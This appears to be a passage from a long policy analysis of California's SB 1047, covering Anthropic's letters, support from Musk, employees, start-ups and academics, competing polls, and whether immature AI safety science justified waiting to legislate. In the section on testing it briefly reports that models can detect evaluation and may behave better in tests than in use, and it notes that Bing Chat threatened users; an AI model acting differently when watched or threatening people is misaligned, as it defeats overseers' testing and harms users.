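Anthropic saw three main benefits in the bill. Some companies still had no safety plan or were vague about theirs, and the bill would make them adopt one and be honest about it. It would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its plan. And it would give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk instead of only making their models more powerful. In July Anthropic had used the immaturity of that science to argue against prescriptive rules. In August it still made that argument, but it also counted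 the immaturity as a reason to want the bill.

Anthropic's most detailed concern was about audits. The Government Operations Agency would issue optional guidance on developers' safety plans and binding rules for auditors, who would check that developers met every duty, including the duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic worried that auditors might treat the guidance as the test of reasonable care, which would make it compulsory in practice. Anthropic did not expect this to happen, but thought the wording allowed it.

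Amodei also objected that the attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. He called this power much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers. That was true of fines, but the July bill had restricted injunctions more tightly. He repeated the complaints about customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and whistleblowers. He thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

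He ended by advising that AI regulation in general should make safety practices transparent, give companies incentives to make them effective, and avoid unnecessary burdens. He blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, because they had "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

### Was this support?

Many people read Anthropic's letter as support for the bill. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reported that the company had "announced its support". The blog Astral Codex Ten published an account in which anonymous supporters of the bill wrote that Anthropic had "dithered" over an earlier version but "ultimately came out in support". The letter was clearly of some use to the bill's campaigners if even they counted Anthropic on their side.

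But Anthropic did not endorse the bill. When co-founder Jack Clark shared the letter, he said it "isn't an endorsement", according to Maginative's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign. The July letter's heading included the words "support if amended", while the August letter's heading gave only the bill's number and author. Fortune understood Amodei to want some framework of this kind, whether or not it was SB 1047. After the Assembly passed the bill, Anthropic pointed to the letter and declined to comment further, techyes reported.

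Clark at some point praised the bill as "a promising first step", according to KQED. Anthropic probably viewed the bill favourably but did not want to campaign for it. When it wanted to back another California bill, SB 53, in September 2025, it used the word "endorsing".

Anthropic kept its word in the literal sense. It had promised support only if legislators accepted all 15 requests, and they refused several. Mowshowitz pointed this out before he had seen the second letter, but still called on the company to support the bill publicly. He thought no one could realistically expect to win more at that stage, with so many other parties to satisfy, and he found it hard to see the remaining complaints as dealbreakers. That is a reasonable criticism of Anthropic's judgement.

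### Did Anthropic weaken the bill's ability to prevent harm?

Many people concerned about AI safety disliked the July letter. A researcher at a top AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety there seemed to broadly support the bill and to be "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Lovely also cited a Vox report that safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight.

They had a strong argument. Governments require drug companies to provide evidence that a medicine is safe before selling it, rather than relying on lawsuits from the families of the dead, because compensation can't reverse the harm. Anthropic's own forecasts make the argument stronger. It told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, but that prescriptive rules might not make sense for another two or three. On those estimates, serious misuse could become possible before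 prescriptive rules were in place.

Anthropic had also recommended its approach to "honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But an accident would mostly harm other people. Liability deters a company only if its managers think an accident is possible, so it may not deter the managers who most need deterring.

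Anthropic argued that prescriptive rules often work in mature industries such as aerospace and car-making, but that AI safety did not yet have established best practices. A state that required the wrong tests could make companies less safe by diverting their effort. This is a good reason not to write detailed test requirements into law, but a weaker reason to stop the state from acting against a plainly bad plan. Even without settled science, a court can see that a company has ignored a risk that all its competitors test for. The final bill let the state act in that situation, while Anthropic's proposal generally would not have.

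Some critics overstated what legislators had given up. In passages that Mowshowitz quoted, the philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, wrote that the bill could basically be used "only after something really bad happens". Both overlooked injunctions. Their criticism fits Anthropic's request much better than the changes Wiener accepted.

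The amendments may also have made the bill easier to pass. Mowshowitz thought the new version would do less good overall than the old one, but was more likely to become law and had a better ratio of benefits to costs. He quoted Samuel Hammond, who had previously thought the bill went too far and now called it "very reasonable". But Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

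### Can liability work after a catastrophe?

Even if managers take the risk seriously, their company can't lose more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a company worth $20 billion causes $200 billion of damage, bankruptcy limits its loss to about a tenth of the harm, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. The problem is worst for the events the bill was meant to prevent, since no developer could pay for a pandemic.

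Liability would also be hard to prove. Victims or the state would have to show that a defect in the plan had materially contributed to the catastrophe, while the company would have excellent lawyers and most of the evidence. Marcus warned that such cases could take many years and that companies might "simply roll the dice".

These objections are weaker for smaller disasters. Lovely reported that Anthropic had taken $6 billion in investment from Google and Amazon. A developer with that much investment could probably pay for the damage from the $600 million attack in the example, and would have a strong reason to prevent it. The final bill's joint liability for affiliated companies would also have made it harder for a developer to shield its assets from claims.

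No version of the bill solved the problem for the largest disasters, because the July bill's fines were tiny compared with the damage. One remedy is to require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake checks their precautions. In August Anthropic mentioned regulating insurance as one possible incentive, along with rewarding private regulators for preventing catastrophes, but it had asked for neither in July. Its deterrence model would therefore have worked best for accidents that a company could survive and afford, and would have needed something more for larger ones.

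### Did the cautious wording help Newsom to veto the bill?

Newsom was under pressure from both sides, and Anthropic was the large developer most likely to support the bill. If Anthropic had plainly asked him to sign it, he would have found it harder to say that the bill was bad for the industry. Anthropic instead sent him a letter in which it listed the bill's flaws and expressed uncertainty about its overall value. It also wrote that California would be dealing with AI regulation for years, whether or not SB 1047 became law. Newsom could therefore veto the bill without rejecting a direct appeal from Anthropic.

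On the other hand, Newsom already had better excuses for a veto than Anthropic's letter. OpenAI, Google and Meta had objected to the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto it. Supporters could cite Anthropic's letter in response, since it showed that a company that would have to obey the law expected it to do more good than harm. It is impossible to know whether a warmer letter would have changed his decision.

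Amodei may also have had real doubts about the bill, in which case hiding them to make the letter more persuasive would have been misleading. But he could have said he was unsure and still recommended signing, as people often do when they have to decide by a deadline.

### How Anthropic does on the five questions

Anthropic was much more specific than OpenAI or, according to the available reports, Google and Meta. It named sections of the bill and proposed a fix for nearly every complaint. Opponents such as software industry associations argued against the whole bill on the grounds that AI safety science was immature. Anthropic used that argument mainly against clauses that depended on the science, such as the standards for safety plans and the detail required of tests. It gave other reasons for its complaints about customer checks and whistleblower protections.

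Anthropic's advance commitment was weaker than it looked because it depended on all 15 requests. If legislators refused to change the 72-hour deadline, Anthropic was released from its promise just as fully as if they refused to abolish the Frontier Model Division. The company had already divided its requests into major and minor ones, so it could have promised support in return for the major ones alone. That would have given legislators a much clearer incentive.

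The best evidence for Anthropic's sincerity is that its position changed when the bill changed. In July it said it would not support the existing text, and in August it thought the new version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Most of its remaining concerns were earlier requests that legislators had refused. Its complaint about audits was new, but legislators had since added binding agency rules for auditors and moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026.

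Anthropic does worse on consistency. In 2023 Amodei asked the US Senate for mandatory safety tests that a model could fail. A year later his company wanted California to let developers decide what their safety plans contained. Amodei had warned the senators that the science of testing was immature, but that explains only part of the difference. If we fault OpenAI because Kwon dropped Altman's request for licences and tests, we should fault Anthropic for this retreat too. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill, and did not mention that opposition in either letter.

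Many of Anthropic's requests also served its own interests. Narrower whistleblower protections, slower incident reports and weaker enforcement before harm occurred would all have made the bill less burdensome for it. Dropping the customer checks would have helped its investors Google and Amazon, which both rent out computing power on a large scale. But Anthropic also offered to share liability for catastrophes that other people carried out using its models, and it publicly said that a bill Google opposed had merit. Those positions could have been expensive, although Anthropic's existing safety policy would have made compliance cheaper than for a developer without one.

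Anthropic also gave a rough time limit for its argument that more research was needed. Amodei wrote in August 2024 that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The shorter end of that estimate was August 2026, so people can now ask Anthropic which practices it considers settled enough to require by law.

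## Who inside the industry supported the bill?

Of the large developers, only Anthropic wrote that SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, but it did not endorse the bill. The owner of xAI, a few smaller companies, and about 120 current and former employees of frontier developers backed it.

### Elon Musk and xAI

On August 26, 2024, two days before the Assembly vote, Elon Musk posted on X that the bill was "a tough call" but that California should "probably" pass it. He wrote that for over 20 years he had advocated regulating AI like other technologies that might endanger the public, according to The Hill's *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation*.

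xAI itself does not appear to have taken a formal position. On the day of the veto the bill's sponsors listed their supporters in a press release, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They named three start-ups as part of their coalition, but mentioned Musk only as someone who had praised the bill. If xAI had endorsed it, they would have had every reason to say so.

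SB 1047 would have been a poor way for Musk to burden his competitors, which is one suspected motive for his support. His own company, xAI, was likely to train covered models, since it had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, xAI had apparently not published a safety framework, so complying might well have cost it more than it cost them.

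A grudge against OpenAI is a more plausible motive. Musk co-founded the company in 2015, later fell out with Altman, and had sued it twice. He posted his support five days after OpenAI came out against the bill. But there is no direct evidence that a grudge was his reason, and, as Lovely noted in The American Prospect, he had been publicly warning about AI for at least a decade.

Musk had also just discussed the bill with Dan Hendrycks, who helped write it. Hendrycks advised xAI on safety and directed the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was one of the bill's sponsors. Musk had publicly insulted Wiener in July, so his support was not a favour to Wiener.

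Musk's long-held concern is therefore the best explanation of his post, but we can learn little from it about what xAI would have accepted. He didn't mention any specific clause, made no commitments for xAI, and hedged his support.

### The employees' letter

On September 9, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of frontier developers published a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Other counts are as low as 113. The signatories came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

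They warned Newsom that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

Axios gave a single total for current and former staff, so it is unclear how many signatories still worked for the companies. The sponsors later blurred the distinction further by claiming the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies". None of the three signatories Axios named was defying a current employer that opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner had already backed the bill. Keele's signature is still interesting because a company's senior lawyer is well placed to judge how a new liability law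 would affect it.

| Employer | Its position on the bill | How the letter differed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, preferring federal rules | Supported a state law |
| Google | Opposed | Supported the bill |
| Meta | Opposed, calling duties on open models unrealistic | Called testing and safeguards feasible |
| Anthropic | Benefits likely outweighed costs, but no endorsement | Supported the bill outright |
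| xAI | No known formal position, though Musk was in favour | Little or no difference |

SB 1047 included whistleblower protections, which some AI company employees had already asked for. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, The Markup reported. That month, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis of the bill with a statement from current and former employees of frontier companies. Since 2022, California had let workers speak about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. SB 1047 would also have protected workers who told the state about catastrophic risks.

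Other employees spoke anonymously. One researcher at a leading company told Lovely that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad", and several scoffed at the idea that developers would change their behaviour to escape it. A senior safety researcher thought that voluntary safety policies would work until companies got close to human-level AI, when competition would override them. Lovely favoured the bill and chose whom to quote, so these remarks show that such views existed inside the companies but not how common they were.

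### Smaller companies

The three start-ups the sponsors listed were Imbue, Magic and Notion. Notion makes productivity software that runs on other companies' models. In a letter to Newsom and legislative leaders on August 16, its co-founder Simon Last argued that companies like his could not be solely responsible for the safety of systems they had not built (full text in Notion 2024). He added that a catastrophe caused by one product would damage trust in everyone else's. To critics who wanted to regulate only harmful uses of AI, he replied that murder is already illegal, yet governments still require background checks for gun buyers.

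Last admitted that Notion "would not face any new burdens" under the bill, so Notion risked little by supporting it. Its support is better evidence against the argument that the bill would hurt start-ups indirectly by making good models scarcer, because Last wrote that Notion was not worried about indirect effects. He also still defended the stricter "reasonable assurance" standard a day after the Assembly committee agreed to amendments that softened it.

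Magic may have had more to lose by supporting the bill, because it trained its own models and could one day have passed the thresholds. It was also one of the few companies that already had a safety policy. But many founders disagreed with all three companies, and Y Combinator's letter against the bill had 130 signatures.

### Hinton and Bengio

On August 7, 2024, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, along with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hinton and Bengio helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton had worked at Google until 2023, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal.

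*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Under the bill, developers would need no licence or official permission, would assess their own risks, and would not automatically be liable for a catastrophe. The four professors accepted that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain, but thought some could appear within years. They considered the risks likely and serious enough to justify testing and basic precautions.

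They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. This argument works for liability after a catastrophe, since a company that expects no catastrophe should expect to pay nothing. It works less well for audits and yearly statements, which cost money whether or not the danger is real.

Hinton gave a more personal reason for supporting the bill in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted after the veto (*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). He said that forty years earlier, when he was training early versions of the algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT, nobody had foreseen how far AI would go. He was still passionate about its uses in science and medicine, but wanted "legislation with real teeth".

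Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were freer to support the bill publicly than a company's chief scientist would be. Their eminence does not settle whether the bill was a good one, because Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and worked for Meta, opposed it.

### What the polls found

Both sides also claimed to have the public behind them. The polls give very different answers, mostly because they describe different bills.

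The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran its own series, beginning with *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce's poll appears in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, the sister organisation of another sponsor of the bill, paid YouGov for a national poll and published it as *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI also worked with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill, on a question both could accept, and reported the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

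| Date in 2024 | Commissioned by | People asked | Arguments in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% | Not given |
| July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 US voters | None against | 80% wanted Newsom to sign | Not given |
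| September | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* found 65 percent support in early August, and AIPI found 70 percent support later that month.

It was hard to answer no to the sponsors' poll questions. David Binder Research told voters that companies would have to test powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed a danger of catastrophe. Its description mentioned no costs or objections, and YouGov's was almost the same.

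The Chamber's question was worse. Its pollster told voters that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and might drive jobs out of California. Only a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model could have been fined that much. The poll was right to mention a new state agency, because legislators didn't remove the Frontier Model Division until a few days later, but the division would not have decided how companies developed their models. Just before this question, the pollster told voters that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs within five years, which is more than half the size of the state's workforce.

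A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told Lovely that the Chamber's question was "really badly biased". Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. Even with that wording, fewer than half of the voters polled opposed the bill described.

Critics had complained about AIPI's earlier polls too. In July, AIPI gave voters both sides, but said that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which was far from the best argument against the bill. With Ball's help, AIPI wrote a new question that described the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, as well as the worry that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power. Support was still 62 percent. This is the most trustworthy of the results because someone who wanted a different answer helped write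 the question.

Both camps also asked voters who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred the federal government to the state by 51 percent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted to leave it to Washington regardless. These results are compatible, since many people may have preferred federal rules, as OpenAI did, without wanting to wait indefinitely for them.

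Much of the support was tentative. In July, 59 percent backed the bill, but only 47 percent wanted their legislators to vote for it, and 38 percent weren't sure.

### Did technology workers support it more than other people?

Wiener's office claimed that technology workers were even more likely than the public to support the bill. In AIPI's July poll, 64 percent of respondents who worked in tech were in favour, against 58 percent of everyone else. But the breakdown in AIPI (2024) does not give the number of tech workers. If there were 100 of them, the margin of error for that group would be about 16 points, compared with 5.2 for the whole poll, and the six-point gap would be well within it.

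The tech workers' answers were also inconsistent. Only 46 percent wanted legislators to vote for the bill, yet 64 percent wanted Newsom to sign it. AIPI's announcement, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, reported the 64 percent figure but not the 46 percent. It also appears to have mixed up some results. It put tech workers' support for mandatory testing at 70 percent, but the detailed tables show 60 percent, lower than among other respondents.

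The poll suggests that tech workers were not solidly against SB 1047. But most tech workers have never trained a frontier model, so it is weak evidence of opinion inside OpenAI or Google.

### What a split between staff and management can show

The employees' letter is useful evidence against the claim that developers could not comply with the bill. Meta had complained that the necessary standards did not exist, but people who had worked at frontier companies thought testing and reasonable safeguards were feasible. A company that still disagreed should have been able to explain which tests its own specialists had misjudged.

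The letter is weaker evidence about the companies' motives. Researchers know more than executives about testing a model, but they would not have to defend the company in court or pay the damages. An executive could accept everything the researchers said about testing and still fear the lawsuits. OpenAI's main argument, that the federal government should regulate frontier models, did not depend on whether testing was feasible, so the letter does not show that Kwon was insincere.

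The signatories were also self-selected, and they were a tiny share of the people who worked for the five companies. Former employees could sign more freely, and some had left because they distrusted their employer, as Saunders and Kokotajlo had before they answered OpenAI's letter. Opponents' signatories could be self-selected too, since *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, collected signatures through an online form.

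Current employees who liked the bill might have kept quiet to protect their careers or shares, so the small number of signatures does not mean that most staff agreed with management. Those who signed against their employer's wishes took a risk, which makes their sincerity easier to believe.

The evidence that a company appealed to research to deflect regulation would be stronger if an internal document showed that its experts had told managers a duty was workable before the managers told legislators it was not. Nothing like this has come to light about SB 1047.

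Agreement between staff and executives also doesn't prove that a company would accept binding rules. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a joint statement on slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This time Amodei signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Executives could sign the statement without accepting any legal duty, whereas the employees in 2024 supported a bill that would have let California sue their companies.

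## Was the science of AI safety too young to legislate on?

The employees who signed the September letter told Newsom that companies could feasibly test their models for dangerous abilities. Many of SB 1047's opponents replied that researchers did not yet know how to measure those dangers, and that California therefore had no sound basis for a law. Better research could in principle have answered this objection, unlike OpenAI's argument for federal rules, which did not depend on any research result.

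The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers have no agreed tests for whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe.
2. Without such tests, a developer cannot know what reasonable care requires.
3. Legislators should therefore wait for the research.

For the last step, opponents also had to assume, though they rarely said so, that the research would get done and reach the public if legislators did nothing.

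### Who made the argument, and what they wanted

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the clearest case that the science was too young in a letter to Wiener of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluations for determining with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. On August 19, in a second letter from the House Science Committee Democrats, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, told the Assembly's speaker that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

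Trade associations had been making a similar argument since the spring. In a May 8 letter published by SIIA (2024), ten of them complained that nobody could yet say what would count as industry best practice. They thought it made "far more sense" to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finish its work first. After the bill passed, SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) also signed, told Newsom that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risks of frontier models, which was "simply not the case". NetChoice (2024), which signed the same coalition letter as the R Street Institute, called the harms "entirely theoretical".

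According to CalChamber, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that universities already had far less computing power and data than the large companies, and that the bill would make it harder for them to get the models they needed to train students. If she was right, SB 1047 would have slowed the research that Lofgren wanted to wait for. But her objection depended on the prediction that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models.

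The bill's supporters also accepted that the science was immature. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, told the members of Congress that the field was "still evolving". Gandhi argued that this was a reason to pass the bill, because it would push developers to improve their methods.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Lofgren, August 7 | Put the bill aside for further study |
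| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Leave the subject to Congress, and control the physical tools needed to make weapons |
| CalChamber's coalition | Let NIST finish, then consider safety plans tied to its standards |
| SIIA and CTA | Leave the work to the federal AI Safety Institute |
| NetChoice and its allies | Punish the people who misuse models |
| Anthropic | Let developers choose their methods and hold them liable after a catastrophe |
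| Gandhi | Pass the bill, so that developers have a reason to do the research |

These positions differ mainly over how much harm waiting would do and who should bear the risk in the meantime. The immaturity of the science does not settle either question. Some positions also address only part of the problem. For example, Lofgren and Eshoo's plan to control physical tools might stop someone from making a pathogen, but someone attacking a power grid with software needs no special materials.

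The members who opposed the bill also wrote that state legislatures should defer to Congress on this subject, so a complete set of agreed tests would not have been enough to win their support. But they said they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and they praised the new public reporting requirements, none of which depended on reliable tests. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them to pass the parts they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Two years later, Congress still had not agreed on a plan for frontier AI.

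### Were there really no tests?

Lofgren was right that the field had no standard tests. Each company built its own, and a laboratory result was weak evidence of what a model could do for someone planning an attack. Ten months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what people can already do, and described techniques for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". The report came from a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice in September 2024, and Li was one of the group's three leaders.

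Lofgren was less accurate about the guidance mentioned in the bill. She wrote that developers would have to "adhere" to guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. The bill required developers only to consider such guidance, and NIST had published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models in July. Wiener cited the draft in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* and admitted that NIST had not yet issued a final version. Gandhi wrote, less carefully, that NIST had released guidance.

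Senator Wiener was partly to blame for the confusion. When he announced SB 1047 in February, his office said the bill would help write into law the best practices of a federal consortium that NIST was launching that day. Lofgren's complaint would have been fair at that point.

Companies were already using their own unstandardised tests to make decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues collected several examples of worrying results from 2025. In February OpenAI rated one of its systems as a medium risk for weapons, hacking and acting without human oversight. In April it wrote that its models were almost able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

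Anthropic's decision shows how a developer can act without a definitive test. The company could not tell from its tests whether the model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards, but it adopted them as a precaution. SB 1047 would have required something close to this.

The same examples show how much researchers still had to learn. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one study, but answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing one. Bommasani and colleagues warned that exams designed for people may be a poor guide to what models can do in practice. They also reported new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves better in tests than in use could pass a test it should fail, a problem that hardly featured in the 2024 letters.

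By 2026 the leading developers routinely tested their models for dangerous capabilities, and federal agencies had agreed to test several companies' models, though the arrangements were voluntary and much of the work was secret. The field still lacked a single body that could form an expert consensus, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) listed among the difficulties of regulating AI.

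The first step of the argument, that AI safety lacked agreed tests, was true in 2024 and remains at least partly true. But tests can be useful without being agreed on, and developers had twice promised governments that they would use the tests they had.

### Can a company take reasonable care without agreed standards?

Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care to many industries before those industries had settled on their own rules. A famous American example is *The T. J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, which could have picked up the weather warnings, and the industry had no settled custom of carrying one. The court held the tugs' owners liable anyway. Radios were cheap and reliable by then, and the court thought a whole industry could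 be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $2 million and would help the developer prevent an attack causing $500 million of damage. The tests are worth their cost if they reduce the chance of the attack by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone could be very unsure about the true probability and still conclude that a responsible developer should run the tests.

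Suppose the developer is deciding whether to delay a model, which would cost $200 million. To justify that cost, the delay would have to reduce the probability of the same attack by 40 percentage points. If the possible loss were $100 billion, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. The right decision therefore depends on how likely and how large the catastrophe is, and nobody could estimate either with any confidence.

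Immature science is a weak objection to cheap precautions, such as testing a model, writing down the results and protecting its parameters from theft, though a much better one to expensive precautions. Most of SB 1047's duties were cheap, at least for a company that could spend $100 million on one training run. The main exception was the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced a developer to give up a valuable product on disputed evidence.

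The comparison with the tugboat case also makes the bill look better than it should in one way. People in 1928 understood storms and knew that radios worked, but no one knows how well tests of a model predict a catastrophe. A jury would also judge the developer after the disaster, when warning signs tend to look obvious. SB 1047 gave some protection against this by requiring courts to consider the quality of the developer's plan and compare it with the plans of similar companies. A developer that had used the best available tests and missed something could have cited both in its defense.

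SIIA and CTA told Newsom that SB 1047 would require developers to "attempt the impossible" by anticipating and preventing every possible misuse. About two weeks earlier, legislators had replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care," and even the older standard had not required developers to prevent every misuse. Someone can take reasonable care, the standard used in negligence law, and still fail to prevent an accident.

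### Does waiting produce the evidence?

Wiener told Lofgren that if legislators insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear, they would never pass anything. This was a little unfair to CalChamber's coalition, which had named a specific event to wait for, the completion of NIST's work. But the coalition could not promise that NIST would finish. The Trump administration later renamed and redirected the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST doing much of that work, so a legislature that had agreed to wait might have waited a long time.

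Casper and colleagues make a more general argument against waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these make companies collect and share evidence.

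Companies do not always share safety information voluntarily. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong, so other developers and researchers could not learn from it. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects after release.

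The law can even discourage companies from gathering evidence. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns businesses about putting known dangers in writing, because an opponent's lawyer may show the document to a jury. A company that faces lawsuits but has no duty to keep records may therefore prefer not to investigate dangers closely. This is a problem for any approach that punishes only the results of misuse or carelessness. Anthropic's deterrence model partly avoided it, since developers would still have had to publish a safety plan.

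Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for laws that would produce evidence. Governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would:

- register their most advanced models and publish basic information about them;
- assess the risks themselves and have outsiders do so too;
- document their plans for reducing risk, their security, their computing power and their shutdown procedures;
- report on how people use the models after release, and on serious incidents;
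- label AI-generated content.

The remaining goals are to publish these documents with redactions, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare one developer's documents with another's. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States met one, by having a national institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had even partly adopted the goal of letting courts compare documents. SB 1047 would have let courts do this, and would also have required risk assessments, shutdown plans, public documents, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It had no rule on labelling content, and its auditors would have checked whether a developer was complying with the law rather than separately assessing the model.

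This distinction only partly helps the bill's supporters. The restriction on releasing dangerous models was a substantive rule, so by Casper and colleagues' test the state of the science was a legitimate reason to hesitate over it. They also call the downside of process rules practically negligible. That is plausible for a requirement to register a model, but less so for yearly audits and documents that a court could use against the company. They answer that the leading developers had already promised to take the most burdensome steps.

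Legislators can also give an immature field time to catch up. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding yearly outside audits to SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, but starting only in 2030 so that the new auditing industry could grow. An opponent of SB 1047 whose only worry was a shortage of competent auditors could have asked for a similar delay.

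In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should create new rules only after they understood the marginal risks of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what existing computer systems already make possible. Developers hold much of the evidence about those risks. SB 1047, which the firm had opposed, could have helped the state gain that understanding by making developers share some of this evidence. The firm had not asked for a version of the bill that kept only the duties to share it.

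### Acting before anyone has seen the harm

Lofgren wanted California to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, rather than hypothetical ones. After the veto she said rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). There was much less evidence for the catastrophes SB 1047 aimed to prevent, since none had happened. But if legislators may act only on harms that have already occurred, they cannot prevent the first catastrophe of any kind.

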